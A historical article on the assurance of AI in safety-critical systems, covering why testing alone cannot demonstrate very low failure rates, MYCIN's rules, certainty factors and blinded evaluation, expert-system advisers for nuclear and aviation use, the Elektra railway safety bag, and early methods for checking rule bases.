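# Artificial intelligence in safety-critical systems, from expert systems to deep learning

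## Safety-critical systems, assurance and the three periods

A safety-critical system is one whose failure can kill or injure people, or seriously damage property or the environment. Examples include aircraft flight controls, nuclear shutdown systems, railway signalling and many medical devices. Since the 1970s engineers have tried to bring artificial intelligence into such systems, first as programs built from the rules of human experts, then as small neural networks trained on examples, and since about 2012 as deep networks. Although these techniques have little in common, anyone who proposed to use one had to give a regulator, a hospital or an airline reason to believe that it would not hurt people, or would do so rarely enough.

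Assurance is the work of justifying that belief, and also the resulting confidence. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, give no more than one harmful failure in a million demands as an example of "rarely". *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025) adds in its definition that the confidence holds only while the system operates "within its defined scope". An autopilot that is safe in one aeroplane, for example, may be dangerous in another.

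### From the autopilot's surroundings to its assurance case

Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby have worked on critical software for decades and first wrote about the assurance of AI more than 35 years ago. Their paper *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (2024) sets out in eight steps how engineers traditionally make a system such as an autopilot safe and show that it is safe.

1. Engineers describe the environment: the aeroplane and its aerodynamics, the weather, the sensors and how often they fail, and the pilots.
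2. They write the system requirements, which state the effects that the autopilot is to have on this environment. In altitude-hold mode, for instance, it must keep the aeroplane within some range of a chosen height. How it will do so comes later.
3. They look for hazards. A hazard is a circumstance in the system and its surroundings that can lead to harm, such as the nose pitching down when nobody has commanded it.
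4. They write safety requirements, which constrain the system and set tolerable failure rates. In civil aviation a catastrophic failure must be so unlikely that nobody expects one in the whole life of all aircraft of a type, and no single fault may cause one.
5. They validate these requirements, which means checking that they remove or reduce every hazard. A remedy can bring a hazard of its own (a fire-suppression system may fail too), so the analysis goes round until it settles.
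6. They specify how the autopilot is to work. Any new danger that they notice here goes back to the hazard analysis.
7. They build the autopilot and verify it, checking that specification and implementation satisfy the safety requirements. The usual means are code review, testing and static analysis, the inspection of a program without running it.
8. They assemble an assurance case, a structured argument, with evidence, that the system is acceptable for a stated use. When the claim is about safety, engineers call it a safety case. It supports the decision on whether the aeroplane may enter service.

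The difference between verification and validation matters throughout this history. Verification means checking a system against its written specification, which people can in principle do with perfect accuracy. Validation means checking whether the specification, and the system built to it, meet the real need and deal with the hazards. People can't do this just by consulting a document, because somebody has to imagine what might go wrong.

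According to Bloomfield and Rushby, all accidents of modern aircraft have come from requirements wrongly judged adequate, and none from a failure of verification. They give the example of the Boeing 737 MAX, which had two fatal crashes in which a flight-control function called MCAS acted on a faulty reading from one sensor. The developers had not dealt with the likelihood or the hazards of such a fault. Bloomfield and Rushby are summarising long experience rather than reporting a count, and they define inadequate requirements broadly, to include mistakes about the environment, missed hazards and failures of whole organisations. Their claim is still striking because the industry's verification methods are quite elementary, though slow and expensive.

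Machine learning disrupts verification, the part of the process that aviation could do reliably. Engineers in aviation can verify an implementation because they understand how it behaves in every circumstance, but they can seldom understand learned behaviour this fully. They also still face the older difficulty of finding the hazards and writing adequate requirements.

### Why testing alone is not enough

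Safety standards set requirements by integrity level. At higher levels, a safety function must fail less often and be developed more strictly. *Artificial Intelligence for Safety-Critical Systems in Industrial and Transportation Domains* (Perez-Cerrolaza, Abella and colleagues, 2023) lists SIL 1 to SIL 4 in IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems in industry; ASIL A to D for cars; and DAL E to A, with A the strictest, in avionics. At the strictest levels, the tolerable rate of dangerous failures is about 10⁻⁹ per hour, or one in a billion hours.

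The figure makes sense when applied to a whole fleet. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, noted that at this rate a fleet of 1,000 aircraft still has about a one-in-ten chance of at least one such failure over 30 years, counting only one of the many critical systems on board. Ordinary machine learning is far less reliable. An image classifier that is right 99% of the time and handles ten pictures a second makes a mistake, on average, every ten seconds. Most such mistakes would be harmless, but someone would still have to show which ones are not.

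Could one simply test the autopilot for long enough? Suppose that failures arrive at a constant rate of λ per hour. The chance of seeing none in n hours is then e^(−λn). A tester who has seen none can ask how high λ could be and still leave a one-in-twenty chance of so clean a run:

e^(−λn) = 0.05, so λ = 2.996/n, or about 3/n.

This is the 95% upper bound on the failure rate. To bring it down to 10⁻⁹ per hour, the tester needs about 3 billion failure-free hours, or about 342,000 years. A thousand copies running in parallel would need about 342 years. A single failure during the test would raise the required total to about 4.7 billion hours.

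Two 1993 papers made this argument well known, using different calculations. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli took a stricter target, a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ over a ten-hour mission, and calculated that the expected time to the first failure of a single copy would be 1,141,550 years. Littlewood and Strigini asked for even odds rather than 95% confidence. An observer who has watched a program run for t hours without failure, and knows nothing else about it, can give only even odds that it will run for another t hours without failing. Even odds of a billion hours without failure therefore require a billion hours of failure-free testing, or about 114,000 years.

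According to both papers, debugging does not solve the problem. As engineers remove faults, the remaining ones cause errors less and less often. Littlewood and Strigini cite data from large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in about 5,000 years of running. Having separate teams write several versions of a program and letting the versions vote does not help enough either, because programmers tend to make mistakes on the same difficult inputs. If three versions each failed once in a million runs, independently of one another, two would fail together only about three times in a trillion runs. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment in which John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs and found far more coincident failures than would be expected if the versions failed independently.

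Faster computers have since made very long simulated tests practical. In their retrospective *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) accepted this but replied that doubts would remain about whether the simulated environment is faithful and whether the program that marks each answer right or wrong can be trusted. They also disowned the fixed numerical limits, such as 10⁻⁴ failures per demand, that other writers had attributed to them. The level of dependability that can be demonstrated depends on the system and the evidence available.

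Aircraft do pass certification, so their assurance must rest on more than testing. Bloomfield and Rushby argue that it rests on prior confidence from examining the design. If engineers have good reason to be 95% sure that a system contains no faults, then n hours without failure justify a forecast of about 10n more. A new type with few aircraft in service might need assurance for only 100,000 hours in its first year, which 10,000 hours of testing can supply, and each year without failure then supports the next. The weak point is the 95% figure. Littlewood and Strigini insisted in 1993 that so strong a prior belief needs a scientific foundation, and in their 2011 article they were astonished that users of IEC 61508 still did not agree on what developers can claim from following the practices for a given SIL. If nobody can examine a component in this way, engineers cannot apply the multiplier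 of ten to it.

### Rules, networks, advice and action

An expert system is a program that draws conclusions from a store of explicit knowledge, mostly if-then rules taken from human experts. An example of a rule for a power station is "if the coolant pressure is falling and the pumps are running, then suspect a leak." The rules make up the rule base. A separate part of the program, the inference engine, matches them against the facts of the case and chains them together, using the conclusion of one rule as a condition of the next. People can read the rules and trace any conclusion back through them. With some methods of automated deduction, they can also guarantee that each step follows from the last, but the conclusions can still be false if a rule is wrong or missing.

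A neural network has no such rules to read. It is a mathematical function built from many simple units, each of which multiplies its inputs by numbers called weights, adds up the results and passes the sum through a fixed curve. During training, an algorithm sets the weights by repeatedly running examples through the network, measuring the error and adjusting each weight a little to reduce it. The trained network can approximate complicated relationships, but an engineer can't interpret any single weight on its own. Once training stops, the same input can still give the same output every time, but it is hard to know what the output will be for inputs that nobody has tried.

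Deep networks are neural networks with many layers of units, each layer working on the output of the one before. Earlier networks mostly took in a modest set of measurements, such as speeds and pressures, whereas a deep network can take the raw pixels of a camera image and form its own intermediate features. This made it possible to automate tasks like recognising a pedestrian, for which nobody had managed to write adequate rules. It also removed the explicit specification that verification needs. Perez-Cerrolaza and colleagues note that in machine learning the training examples specify the intended function only implicitly. Engineers cannot check a program line by line against a million photographs.

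How much assurance these programs need depends on what people let them do. An advisory system recommends actions to a person, while an autopilot moves the control surfaces itself. Advice is easier to accept because a competent person can reject it, but that person is then part of the system, and the hazard analysis has to allow for haste, fatigue and misplaced trust. *Artificial Intelligence in Safety-critical Systems*, a 2022 review by Wang and Chung, found that neural networks in such systems typically had only advisory roles. In an intermediate arrangement, the program acts, but a simpler and better assured component, called a guard, checks its outputs and blocks unsafe ones. Guards suit tasks whose answers are hard to find but easy to check.

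### Three periods

From about 1972 to 1990, AI in safety-critical work mainly meant expert systems. The second period, from about 1990 to 2011, began during the second AI winter, a fall in funding and commercial interest that started around 1987 as expert systems disappointed their buyers. Small neural networks then came into use for a few narrow tasks. The deep learning period starts in 2012, when deep networks clearly outperformed other methods in image recognition.

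The best numerical evidence for the last boundary comes from Wang and Chung, who searched three decades of research, found 3,087 papers and kept 92 for close reading. They report great attention to the subject since 2015. The break is sharper in the papers they list than in the total. Sixteen of the 17 papers on ordinary neural networks date from 1995 to 2007, and 27 of the 28 on deep networks date from 2016 to 2020. Only one of these papers, from 2010, falls in the nearly a decade between. The sample is small and depends on what two reviewers judged relevant. It also can't show when the expert-system period ended, because Wang and Chung did not search for expert systems. The largest group, 35 papers on Bayesian networks (diagrams of causes and effects with probabilities attached), shows no such break. Researchers used these networks steadily throughout the three decades, mostly to analyse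 the reliability of other systems.

Other counts date the turn slightly differently. *A Systematic Literature Review about the impact of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), which covers the safety of autonomous vehicles, traces the subject to a 1987 paper but finds continuous growth only from 2014. *How to Certify Machine Learning Based Safety-critical Systems?* (2021) gathered 217 papers from 2015 to 2020. Its authors chose that window themselves, so the total reflects how much people were writing by then, not when they began.

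Practice varies more than publication does, partly because fields differ in how dependable a new system must be. Littlewood and Strigini pointed out that surgery by humans is known to be failure-prone, so even a moderately dependable robot could reduce the risk, while an airliner's flight controls must meet the billion-hour standard from the start. Standards further slow adoption in some industries. IEC 61508 advises against using AI in the safety functions it covers, though developers can still use AI for other purposes in the same plant. Certification also takes time. In the early 1990s, some spacecraft still flew with old, slow computers, partly because newer ones had not yet been certified.

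## Expert systems as advisers and as guards, 1972 to 1991

In the spring of 1972, medical researchers and computer scientists at Stanford University began discussing what became MYCIN, a program to advise doctors on antibiotics. A patient with meningitis, or with bacteria in the blood, needs treatment before the laboratory can identify the organism, and may die if the drug chosen does not work against it. Members of the project later reported, in *Major Lessons from This Work* (1984), that they had found considerable evidence that physicians chose these drugs badly. They intended the program for hospitals and private practices.

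### One rule and the chain behind it

MYCIN's rule base grew to about 500 rules. A typical one is rule 36, which van Melle, in *The Structure of the MYCIN System*, gives both as program code and in English. Slightly shortened, it is:

*If the organism is gram-negative, rod-shaped and anaerobic, then there is suggestive evidence (0.6) that it is Bacteroides.*

"Gram-negative" describes how the organism reacts to a standard laboratory dye, and "anaerobic" means that it grows without oxygen.

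The program used backward chaining, starting from the conclusion it needed and looking for rules that could supply it. To identify an organism, MYCIN retrieved every rule that concluded something about identity, including rule 36, which depends on the dye test, the shape and the response to oxygen. If one of these was unknown, MYCIN looked for other rules that could establish it, then for rules that could establish the conditions of those rules, and so on. A question appeared on the doctor's terminal only when no rule could supply the answer. If the doctor did not know the answer, the program dropped the rule and continued with the others.

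In one of van Melle's examples, the patient is a 55-year-old man with a gram-negative rod in his blood. After asking about fifty questions, MYCIN lists four possible organisms and recommends one antibiotic, gentamicin, that covers all four, with a dose calculated from his weight. The program could recommend a reasonable treatment without a definite diagnosis, which made its task easier than it looks.

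Whenever the program asked a question, the doctor could type WHY to see the rule it was trying to apply. Typing WHY again showed the rule that needed the first rule's conclusion. Typing HOW showed which rules had led to a conclusion already drawn. A specialist who saw a bad conclusion could therefore trace it to a particular rule and correct that rule.

However, MYCIN's explanations showed a doctor which rule the program had applied but often gave no reason to believe the rule. *Major Lessons from This Work* acknowledges that MYCIN stored definitions ("all *E. coli* are gram-negative rods"), causal links ("streptomycin can cause deafness") and chance local associations in the same form.

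### Certainty factors

The specialists who supplied the rules said that a finding "suggests" or "lends credence to" a diagnosis, so the programmers needed a way to calculate with partial belief. They gave each conclusion a certainty factor from −1 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true), such as the 0.6 in rule 36.

Suppose the doctor is certain of the dye test and the shape but gives only 0.8 for "anaerobic". MYCIN takes the lowest of the three values, 0.8, as its belief in the whole condition and multiplies it by the rule's 0.6, so the belief in *Bacteroides* is 0.48. If the belief in a condition is 0.2 or lower, MYCIN treats the condition as unknown and doesn't apply the rule.

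When two rules support the same conclusion with certainty factors a and b, the combined value is

a + b(1 − a).

With 0.6 and 0.4 this gives 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.76. The second rule closes 40% of the gap between 0.6 and certainty, which is 1. The order of the rules does not affect the result, and the total cannot exceed 1.

The formula treats every rule as a separate piece of evidence, which can give misleading results. Ten rules of strength 0.2 add up to 0.89, even if several of them rest on much the same clinical sign. The result also depends on how an expert divides the knowledge into rules. A single rule, "if A or B or C, then D", with a strength of 0.6 gives D 0.6 when A, B and C are all true. MYCIN's developers preferred to split such a rule into three, which gives D 0.94 from the same facts.

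Evidence against a conclusion caused more trouble. At first MYCIN totalled the evidence for and against a conclusion separately, then subtracted the second total from the first. *Uncertainty and Evidential Support*, another chapter of the 1984 book, gives the example of eight or nine rules that together support an organism at 0.999. A single contrary rule of strength 0.8 would reduce this to 0.199, just under the 0.2 threshold, and MYCIN would stop considering the organism. This method occasionally led the program to wrong conclusions. From about 1977 it divided the difference by one minus the smaller of the two values, which gave a result above 0.99 in the same example.

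It was also unclear what certainty factors measured. *Pseudomonas* had a high certainty factor in patients with burns partly because it is often fatal and resists common drugs, so the number reflected both how likely the organism was and how bad it would be to miss it. The project's members had at first formally defined certainty factors in terms of probability theory. According to *Probabilistic Interpretations for MYCIN's Certainty Factors* (1985), that definition is inconsistent with the functions MYCIN used to combine certainty factors.

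People in the project argued about this as early as February 1976. Victor Yu, the physician writing the meningitis rules, used many small values such as 0.05 and 0.1, which counted only when enough of them added up to pass the threshold. William Clancey objected that combinations of such rules could lead to a conclusion even when they made no medical sense together, whereas a doctor who saw all the facts at once would stop and ask questions. Jan Aikins wondered whether a doctor in Boston could add a meningitis rule without harming the system. Their worry matters for assurance because the great attraction of rules was that an expert could check them one at a time, which is not enough if the rules give good advice only as a carefully balanced set.

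Clancey and Greg Cooper tested this in 1979. They took ten meningitis cases and rounded every certainty factor in the rule base to coarser scales. When only the values 0, ⅓, ⅔ and 1 remained, the recommended treatment changed in one case. With only 0, ½ and 1, MYCIN's list of organisms changed in nine cases but the treatment changed in three, probably because one drug covers many organisms. Ten cases is a small sample, but the result suggests that MYCIN's advice depended little on the exact numbers. A missing or mistaken rule could do more harm, and methods for finding such errors were only beginning to appear.

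### A blinded test against doctors

An early evaluation of MYCIN on blood infections was hard to interpret because the judges knew which advice came from the program and disagreed about the best treatment. Yu, Fagan and colleagues therefore designed a blinded comparison on meningitis, reported in *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (1979).

A physician unfamiliar with MYCIN's methods and its meningitis rules picked ten difficult cases from the records of a county hospital, which had to include tuberculous, fungal, viral and bacterial meningitis. For each case the researchers summarized the patient's condition up to the start of treatment. They ran MYCIN on the summaries and also gave them to five faculty specialists in infectious disease at Stanford, a research fellow, a resident (a doctor in training) and a medical student. The doctors and the student could consult any book and take as long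 as they liked. The treatments the patients had actually received made up a tenth set of prescriptions.

Eight specialists from other institutions, all of whom had published on the treatment of meningitis, then judged the prescriptions. The researchers put them in a standard format and random order, and did not tell the judges that one prescriber was a computer program. Each judge rated every prescription as equivalent to his own choice, an acceptable alternative, or not acceptable. With ten cases and eight judges, each prescriber received 80 ratings.

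| Prescriber | Ratings of equivalent or acceptable | Cases acceptable to most judges (of 10) | Cases in which the drugs missed a treatable organism |
|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 65% | 7 | 0 |
| Best-rated faculty specialist | 62.5% | 5 | 1 |
| Research fellow | 60% | 5 | 1 |
| Treatment actually given | 57.5% | 7 | 0 |
| Resident | 45% | 3 | 1 |
| Lowest-rated faculty specialist | 42.5% | 3 | 0 |
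| Medical student | 30% | 1 | 3 |

The five faculty specialists averaged 55.5%. MYCIN scored highest, but only two ratings out of 80 ahead of the best specialist. A statistical test showed that the ten prescribers differed in quality. This was to be expected with the student at 30%, and it does not prove that MYCIN was better than good specialists. The study does support the conclusion that MYCIN's choices were about as acceptable as the specialists'.

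The judges rejected 35% of MYCIN's prescriptions, but much of this reflects disagreement among the judges. The program failed to satisfy a majority of them in three cases, and in each it had recommended penicillin alone. In one, a case of meningococcal meningitis, four judges had also chosen penicillin, while the other four wanted a second drug until the laboratory had identified the organism. In the other cases, most judges preferred two drugs. Penicillin would have worked against the organism eventually found in all three patients, but that does not make the judges wrong, since a doctor must also treat for organisms that are likely at the time, even if they later turn out to be absent.

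The program did well for reasons one would expect of a rule base. Five of the seven missed organisms in the study came from a single case of tuberculous meningitis, in which a week of headache and other symptoms before admission was a subtle clue. A program applies its rule about a rare disease every time, while a doctor may not think of the disease. MYCIN also recommended few drugs. Like MYCIN, the doctors who had treated the patients missed no organisms, but they gave two or three drugs in eight cases, and in six of these one drug or none would have been enough.

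Ten cases are very weak evidence of safety. If MYCIN's drugs missed a treatable organism in a fraction p of all such cases, the chance of seeing no miss in ten would be (1 − p)¹⁰. This is still about 5% when p is 0.26, so at the 95% level the test cannot rule out a miss in one patient in four. The calculation is only a rough guide, because the cases were deliberately chosen to be hard rather than sampled at random. Yu and colleagues acknowledged that the number of cases was the study's main limitation, and said that further tests on several hundred cases had confirmed MYCIN's competence.

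The test also began after somebody had examined the patient, ordered the laboratory tests and written a careful summary. Nobody yet knew how MYCIN would perform with a tired doctor typing in the facts at night, or whether that doctor would notice a bad recommendation. Yu and colleagues called for studies in a clinical environment and listed the program's effect on patient care, its cost and its legal implications among the open questions.

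### Why MYCIN stayed in the laboratory

Nobody carried out the planned trial on hospital wards. According to *Human Engineering of Medical Expert Systems*, also from the 1984 book, MYCIN was ready for clinical testing, but its developers expected doctors to reject it. Most doctors were satisfied with the way they already chose antibiotics. To consult it, they would have had to find a free terminal, log on and type in answers, many of them laboratory results that another Stanford computer already held. The program ran on a shared research machine, and when that machine was busy, a consultation could take half an hour or even an hour.

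Yu and another of the project's physicians were also leaving Stanford, funding to extend the rules was hard to find, and the computer scientists wanted to move on to new designs. Work on MYCIN stopped in late 1978, and within five years its advice was out of date because a new generation of antibiotics had changed the treatment of several common infections. A hospital that relied on the rule base would have needed specialists to keep revising it, and each revision would have reopened the question of whether the program was safe.

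The group drew on this experience in ONCOCIN, a program that helped doctors give chemotherapy to cancer patients under experimental treatment plans. Its developers began by studying how information moved through the Stanford oncology clinic. Doctors there used ONCOCIN on a limited scale from May 1981. They entered data into a copy of the paper form they already had to fill in, which took five to seven minutes, and they could accept or change the recommended treatment. The developers took most of the rules from the written plans and asked specialists mainly about unusual situations. This was a much easier starting point than for MYCIN, whose rules had to come from conversations with experts.

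ONCOCIN was an exception. In *Artificial Intelligence in Medicine*, published in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, Schwartz, Patil and Szolovits (1987) wrote that few programs, if any, were actively consulting for physicians. They blamed much of this on the rules. Rules look independent, but an author has to anticipate how each will interact with every other, and as a rule base grows, new rules interfere with old ones in ways that are hard to predict or repair. Rule-based medical programs had found practical use only in a few narrow tasks, such as interpreting lung-function tests.

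They found that nearly all the successes of rule-based systems had come in commercial work such as diagnosing faults in telephone lines, planning maintenance for large power stations and configuring computers. These domains were limited, and mistakes in them were tolerable. For example, a telephone company that overlooks a faulty line can send someone the next day.

### Advisers for control rooms and cockpits

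Nuclear control rooms and aircraft cockpits are narrower domains than internal medicine, but they have as little tolerance for error. Engineers proposed expert systems there mainly to diagnose faults and advise the people in charge during an emergency.

The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania gave the nuclear industry a reason to be interested in expert systems. The operators had misread the state of the reactor and cut back its emergency cooling. In 1982 William Nelson described REACTOR, an expert system under development at EG&G Idaho, a contractor that ran a government nuclear laboratory. REACTOR compared instrument readings with the patterns of known accidents. If none matched, it used a description of the plant to work out which equipment could still perform a necessary function, such as cooling the core, and recommended using it. REACTOR was a prototype and was not part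 of a working plant's safety equipment. Interest continued, and in February 1990 the International Atomic Energy Agency published a technical document titled *Use of Expert Systems in Nuclear Safety*.

In the later 1980s, researchers at NASA's Langley Research Center developed Faultfinder to help aircraft crews diagnose failures in engines and other systems during flight. Like REACTOR, it worked in two stages. It first tried rules that linked symptoms to known faults. If these gave no answer, it used a model of how the aircraft's parts affect one another to produce a less specific diagnosis. Faultfinder, too, remained a research prototype.

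Both systems had a second stage because no list of rules could cover every emergency. Accidents often combine failures in ways that nobody has written a rule for. Reasoning from a model of the plant or aircraft helps, but the advice then depends on whether the model is accurate and still describes the machine after it has been damaged.

Testing was also harder than it had been for MYCIN. The Stanford group could draw on hundreds of past meningitis patients, while serious reactor accidents and engine failures were rare. Developers would have to rely heavily on simulated accidents, which might not resemble real ones. The operator would also receive the advice while alarms were sounding, with little time to check it.

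### Elektra's safety bag

Schwartz and his co-authors mentioned in passing that such programs could instead check a physician's plan, which they wrote is far easier for a program than creating one. Engineers in Austria were already applying the same idea to railways.

Equipment called an interlocking keeps trains from colliding where tracks join and cross. When a signaller requests a route through a station, the interlocking moves the points (the movable rails that direct a train onto one track or another), locks them and clears the signal. People may die if it does this while another train is on the route, or if it lets the points move under a passing train.

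Alcatel Austria, the main supplier of signalling to the Austrian railways, began to develop an electronic interlocking called Elektra in 1985. Kantz and Koza (1995) explain in *The ELEKTRA railway signalling system* that the engineers built two channels of different design to meet the safety requirements. One channel sets the routes. The other, called the safety bag, checks each command, and a command takes effect only if the safety bag approves it. The engineers wrote the safety bag separately, as an expert system. For the prototype, which they described at a 1986 conference in Innsbruck, they planned about 100 to 200 safety assertions, written as if-then rules in an AI language called OPS83.

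A rule of this kind might be "if a section of the route is occupied, then refuse to clear the signal". The safety bag needs rules only about what must never happen, not about how to run a station, which route is the most convenient or which train should go first.

Separately written versions of one program tend to fail on the same difficult inputs, but Elektra's two channels have different tasks, so an input that makes a route hard to find need not make it hard to check. Engineers still could not calculate the chance of both channels failing together by multiplying their failure rates. If the railway's written rules omitted a hazard, both channels would probably fail to guard against it, and a false report that a track is clear could cause errors in both. Elektra also runs three copies of its computers at once, but this protects mainly against breakdowns, since every copy would contain any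 mistake in the program.

Rules suited the safety bag largely because the safety conditions of a railway already existed in writing. Railways had worked them out over decades, often after accidents, and signalling engineers knew them well. Nobody had to interview experts to obtain them, as at Stanford, or decide between specialists who disagreed. The conditions also change more slowly than antibiotics do, and they are definite. A signaller needs to know whether a signal may be cleared, and could not use a certainty factor of 0.6.

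A guard can also avoid some of the trouble with interacting rules. If every command must satisfy every rule, a new rule can cause more refusals but can never let through a command that the earlier rules would have blocked. A badly chosen rule may still stop traffic for no reason. In MYCIN, by contrast, a new rule could raise the belief that one organism was present or lower the belief that another was, and so change the treatment in either direction.

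Refusal is also safe on a railway, at least in the short term, because when the safety bag rejects a command, the signal stays red and the trains wait. An aircraft in flight can't stop and wait, so if a guard blocks an autopilot's command, something else has to take over, and engineers have to show that the backup is safe too. Designers who later put guards around neural networks faced the same problem.

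Unlike MYCIN, REACTOR and Faultfinder, Elektra went into service. By 1995 Kantz and Koza could report on experience in the field, and in January 2002 Alcatel delivered an Elektra installation with 188 points for the marshalling yard at Wels. The company called it the largest electronic interlocking in operation in Austria, according to Progressive Railroading's *Austrian Railways selects Alcatel for electronic interlocking system* (2002). Railways evidently accepted the system as a whole, but even a long accident-free record would not show how much the safety bag contributed, because it has nothing dangerous to block when the route-setting channel works correctly. Measuring the guard's value would require knowing how often it had refused unsafe commands.

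## How rule-based systems were checked, 1982 to 1995

MYCIN's rules were easy to read one at a time, but nobody could foresee every way in which 500 of them would combine. TEIRESIAS, a program from a 1976 Stanford doctoral thesis, gave rule writers some help by finding patterns in the existing rules and flagging any new rule that broke one. For example, if every existing rule that mentioned two particular facts also mentioned the patient's age, and a doctor added a rule with those two facts but not age, TEIRESIAS prompted the doctor to say whether the rule needed a clause about age. It could not tell a mistake from a legitimate exception, and a mistake common to all the old rules would have become part of the pattern.

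In *An Approach to Verifying Completeness and Consistency in a Rule-Based Expert System* (1982), Suwa, Scott and Shortliffe described a more systematic checker they had built for the chemotherapy program ONCOCIN. Their later version of the work, *Completeness and Consistency in a Rule-Based System*, distinguished checking that the knowledge is correct from checking that the program applies it correctly. Their checker dealt with part of the first task.

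### Five rules and a table

*Quality Measures and Assurance for AI Software* (Rushby, 1988), a report for NASA, describes a method for checking rules. The checker first groups rules that set the same variable, such as the dose of one drug. For each group, it then builds a table of every combination of conditions and the value the rules conclude for each, and checks the table for problems.

Here are five invented rules, in which the white-cell count and the platelet count can each be normal or low:

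1. If white cells and platelets are both normal, then give the full dose.
2. If white cells are low and platelets are normal, then give half the dose.
3. If white cells are low, then give half the dose.
4. If white cells and platelets are both low, then give no dose.
5. If the patient is on half the dose, then white cells are low.

The first four all set the dose, so they share a table.

| White cells | Platelets | Rules that apply | Dose |
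|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Normal | 1 | Full |
| Low | Normal | 2 and 3 | Half |
| Low | Low | 3 and 4 | Half and none |
| Normal | Low | None | Unknown |

Rules 3 and 4 conflict when both counts are low, and the dose may then depend on which rule the inference engine tries first. Rule 3 subsumes rule 2, meaning it reaches the same conclusion from fewer conditions, so rule 2 adds nothing. This redundancy is harmless unless the program uses certainty factors like MYCIN's, which would count the same evidence twice. The last row shows a missing rule.

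Rule 5 causes a different problem, which the table does not show. If the laboratory has not reported the white-cell count, a program that chains backwards tries to establish it with rule 5, which depends on the dose, which depends on the white-cell count, so the program loops. To find this, a checker has to follow the chain from rule to rule. Engineers at Lockheed included such a test in their program CHECK, which they described in *Checking an Expert Systems Knowledge Base for Consistency and Completeness* (1985). CHECK also looked for conditions that make no difference, values that are not on the permitted list (a platelet count of "lo", say) and conclusions that nothing else in the program uses. Its developers wrote it for Lockheed's own expert system software, but said in *Checking a Knowledge-Based System for Consistency and Completeness* (1987) that the algorithms would suit many other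 rule-based systems.

The Stanford checker treated every combination of conditions without a rule as a gap. Two conditions with two values each give four combinations, ten give 1,024, and twenty give more than a million. Some of these combinations never occur in a patient, so a specialist had to decide which of the reported gaps mattered.

### Consistent but wrong

Suppose the developers delete rules 3 and 5 and fill the gap with a new rule: "If white cells are normal and platelets are low, then give the full dose." Every combination now leads to exactly one dose, so the checker reports no problems. But the new rule could cause fatal bleeding, because platelets help blood to clot and many chemotherapy drugs reduce them further. The checker would also pass a rule base in which a typist had swapped "full dose" and "no dose" throughout, because it compares symbols and contains no information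 about blood.

Sally Johnson of NASA's Langley Research Center pointed out that consistency and completeness checks find only a limited number of error types, specified in advance. In *Validation of Highly Reliable, Real-Time Knowledge-Based Systems*, Johnson proposed that developers also ask their experts for "metaknowledge", which includes statements of what the system must never do. A checker given the statement "never give the full dose when either count is low" could find the dangerous rule above, but an expert would first have to think of that statement.

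The early checkers also missed contradictions that no single pair of rules contains. Rushby shows this with five abstract rules, of which four do the damage. With an engine in place of his letters, those four are:

- If oil pressure is low or vibration is high, then a bearing is failing.
- If vibration is high or the sensor has failed its self-test, then the sensor is faulty.
- If a bearing is failing, then shut the engine down.
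- If the sensor is faulty, then do not shut the engine down.

High vibration alone leads to both an order to shut down and an order not to. A program that compares rules two at a time misses this conflict because the rules that give these orders have different conditions. Kirstie Bellman and Donald Walter, whose method Rushby explains, worked back from each conclusion to all the starting facts that could produce it. In this example, the order to shut down follows from low oil pressure or high vibration, and the opposite order follows from high vibration or a failed self-test. Both conditions can be true at once, so the rule base is inconsistent.

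The same method finds gaps. In one of Bellman and Walter's examples, the rules for one case covered readings above and below 6 but not 6 itself. They needed several pages of algebra to show that something was missing. Rushby gave the question to a theorem prover, a program that searches for mathematical proofs, and it failed to prove that the rules covered everything. When he changed "less than 6" to "6 or less", it found a proof in a couple of seconds.

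It was unclear what "consistent" should mean for a set of rules. In ordinary logic, the statements "if the valve is shut, the pressure is high" and "if the valve is shut and the pump is off, the pressure is not high" are consistent, because both are true when the valve is open. As rules in an expert system, they give contradictory conclusions when the valve is shut and the pump is off. Rushby complained that none of the published checkers had a formal definition of consistency, and Rushby and Whitehurst then developed one in *Formal verification of AI software* (1989).

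The checkers found many problems in real rule bases, which their developers took as proof that the tools worked. Rushby thought it might equally show that rule bases were a dangerously unstructured way to store knowledge, since if such crude tools found mistakes, there were probably deeper ones they missed. As evidence he cited two programs that diagnosed faults in a satellite's power supply. Engineers wrote the first by hand, with 110 rules. A checker similar to CHECK found seven problems in this program, which correctly diagnosed 10 of 14 simulated failures. For the second, the engineers described how the power supply works and had a computer generate 75 rules from the description. This program produced no warnings, diagnosed all 14 failures and took half as long to develop. Fourteen failures on one satellite are weak evidence, but the comparison does show an advantage of using a causal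 model. People can examine the description of the power supply itself, which is much easier to judge than a list of rules.

### Why expert systems were hard to trust

Rushby wrote his report for Langley, where Faultfinder was under development. He concentrated on systems that might advise pilots, none of which was yet in use.

He considered the lack of a specification the first obstacle. Without a written description of what a program should do, nobody can say whether it has failed. A wrong diagnosis may look reasonable until a pathologist performs an autopsy or a mechanic takes the engine apart. His example was R1, a program that worked out how to assemble the parts of VAX computers. Under the acceptance plan, 12 experts were to examine its work on 50 orders at a time until it was good enough. In practice they examined only the ten most recent orders each time, and accepted R1 after five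 rounds. Many of these orders were trivial, and the experts disagreed about the right way to do the others. A year later, a human expert was still changing 40% to 50% of R1's configurations.

Rule-based systems could also be unstable. An inference engine often has to choose among several applicable rules, and the choice can depend on tiny differences in the input or even on irrelevant entries in the knowledge base. Two nearly identical situations may therefore lead to very different advice, so testers can infer little about similar cases from a good result in one. Rushby recommended changing each test case slightly and running it again, which also yields more information from the few cases that experts have time to judge. He also wanted inference engines to have a test mode that follows every successful line of reasoning, not just the first. As Johnson noted, sensitivity to small changes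 is only a sign of a possible error. For example, two illnesses may have almost the same symptoms but need different drugs.

The inference engine could also cause errors. To save time, the usual versions of the AI language Prolog left out a check that stops the program from matching an unknown with an expression that contains the same unknown. Without this check, Prolog can reach conclusions that do not follow from the rules. Confirming every rule in the knowledge base therefore did not guarantee correct answers.

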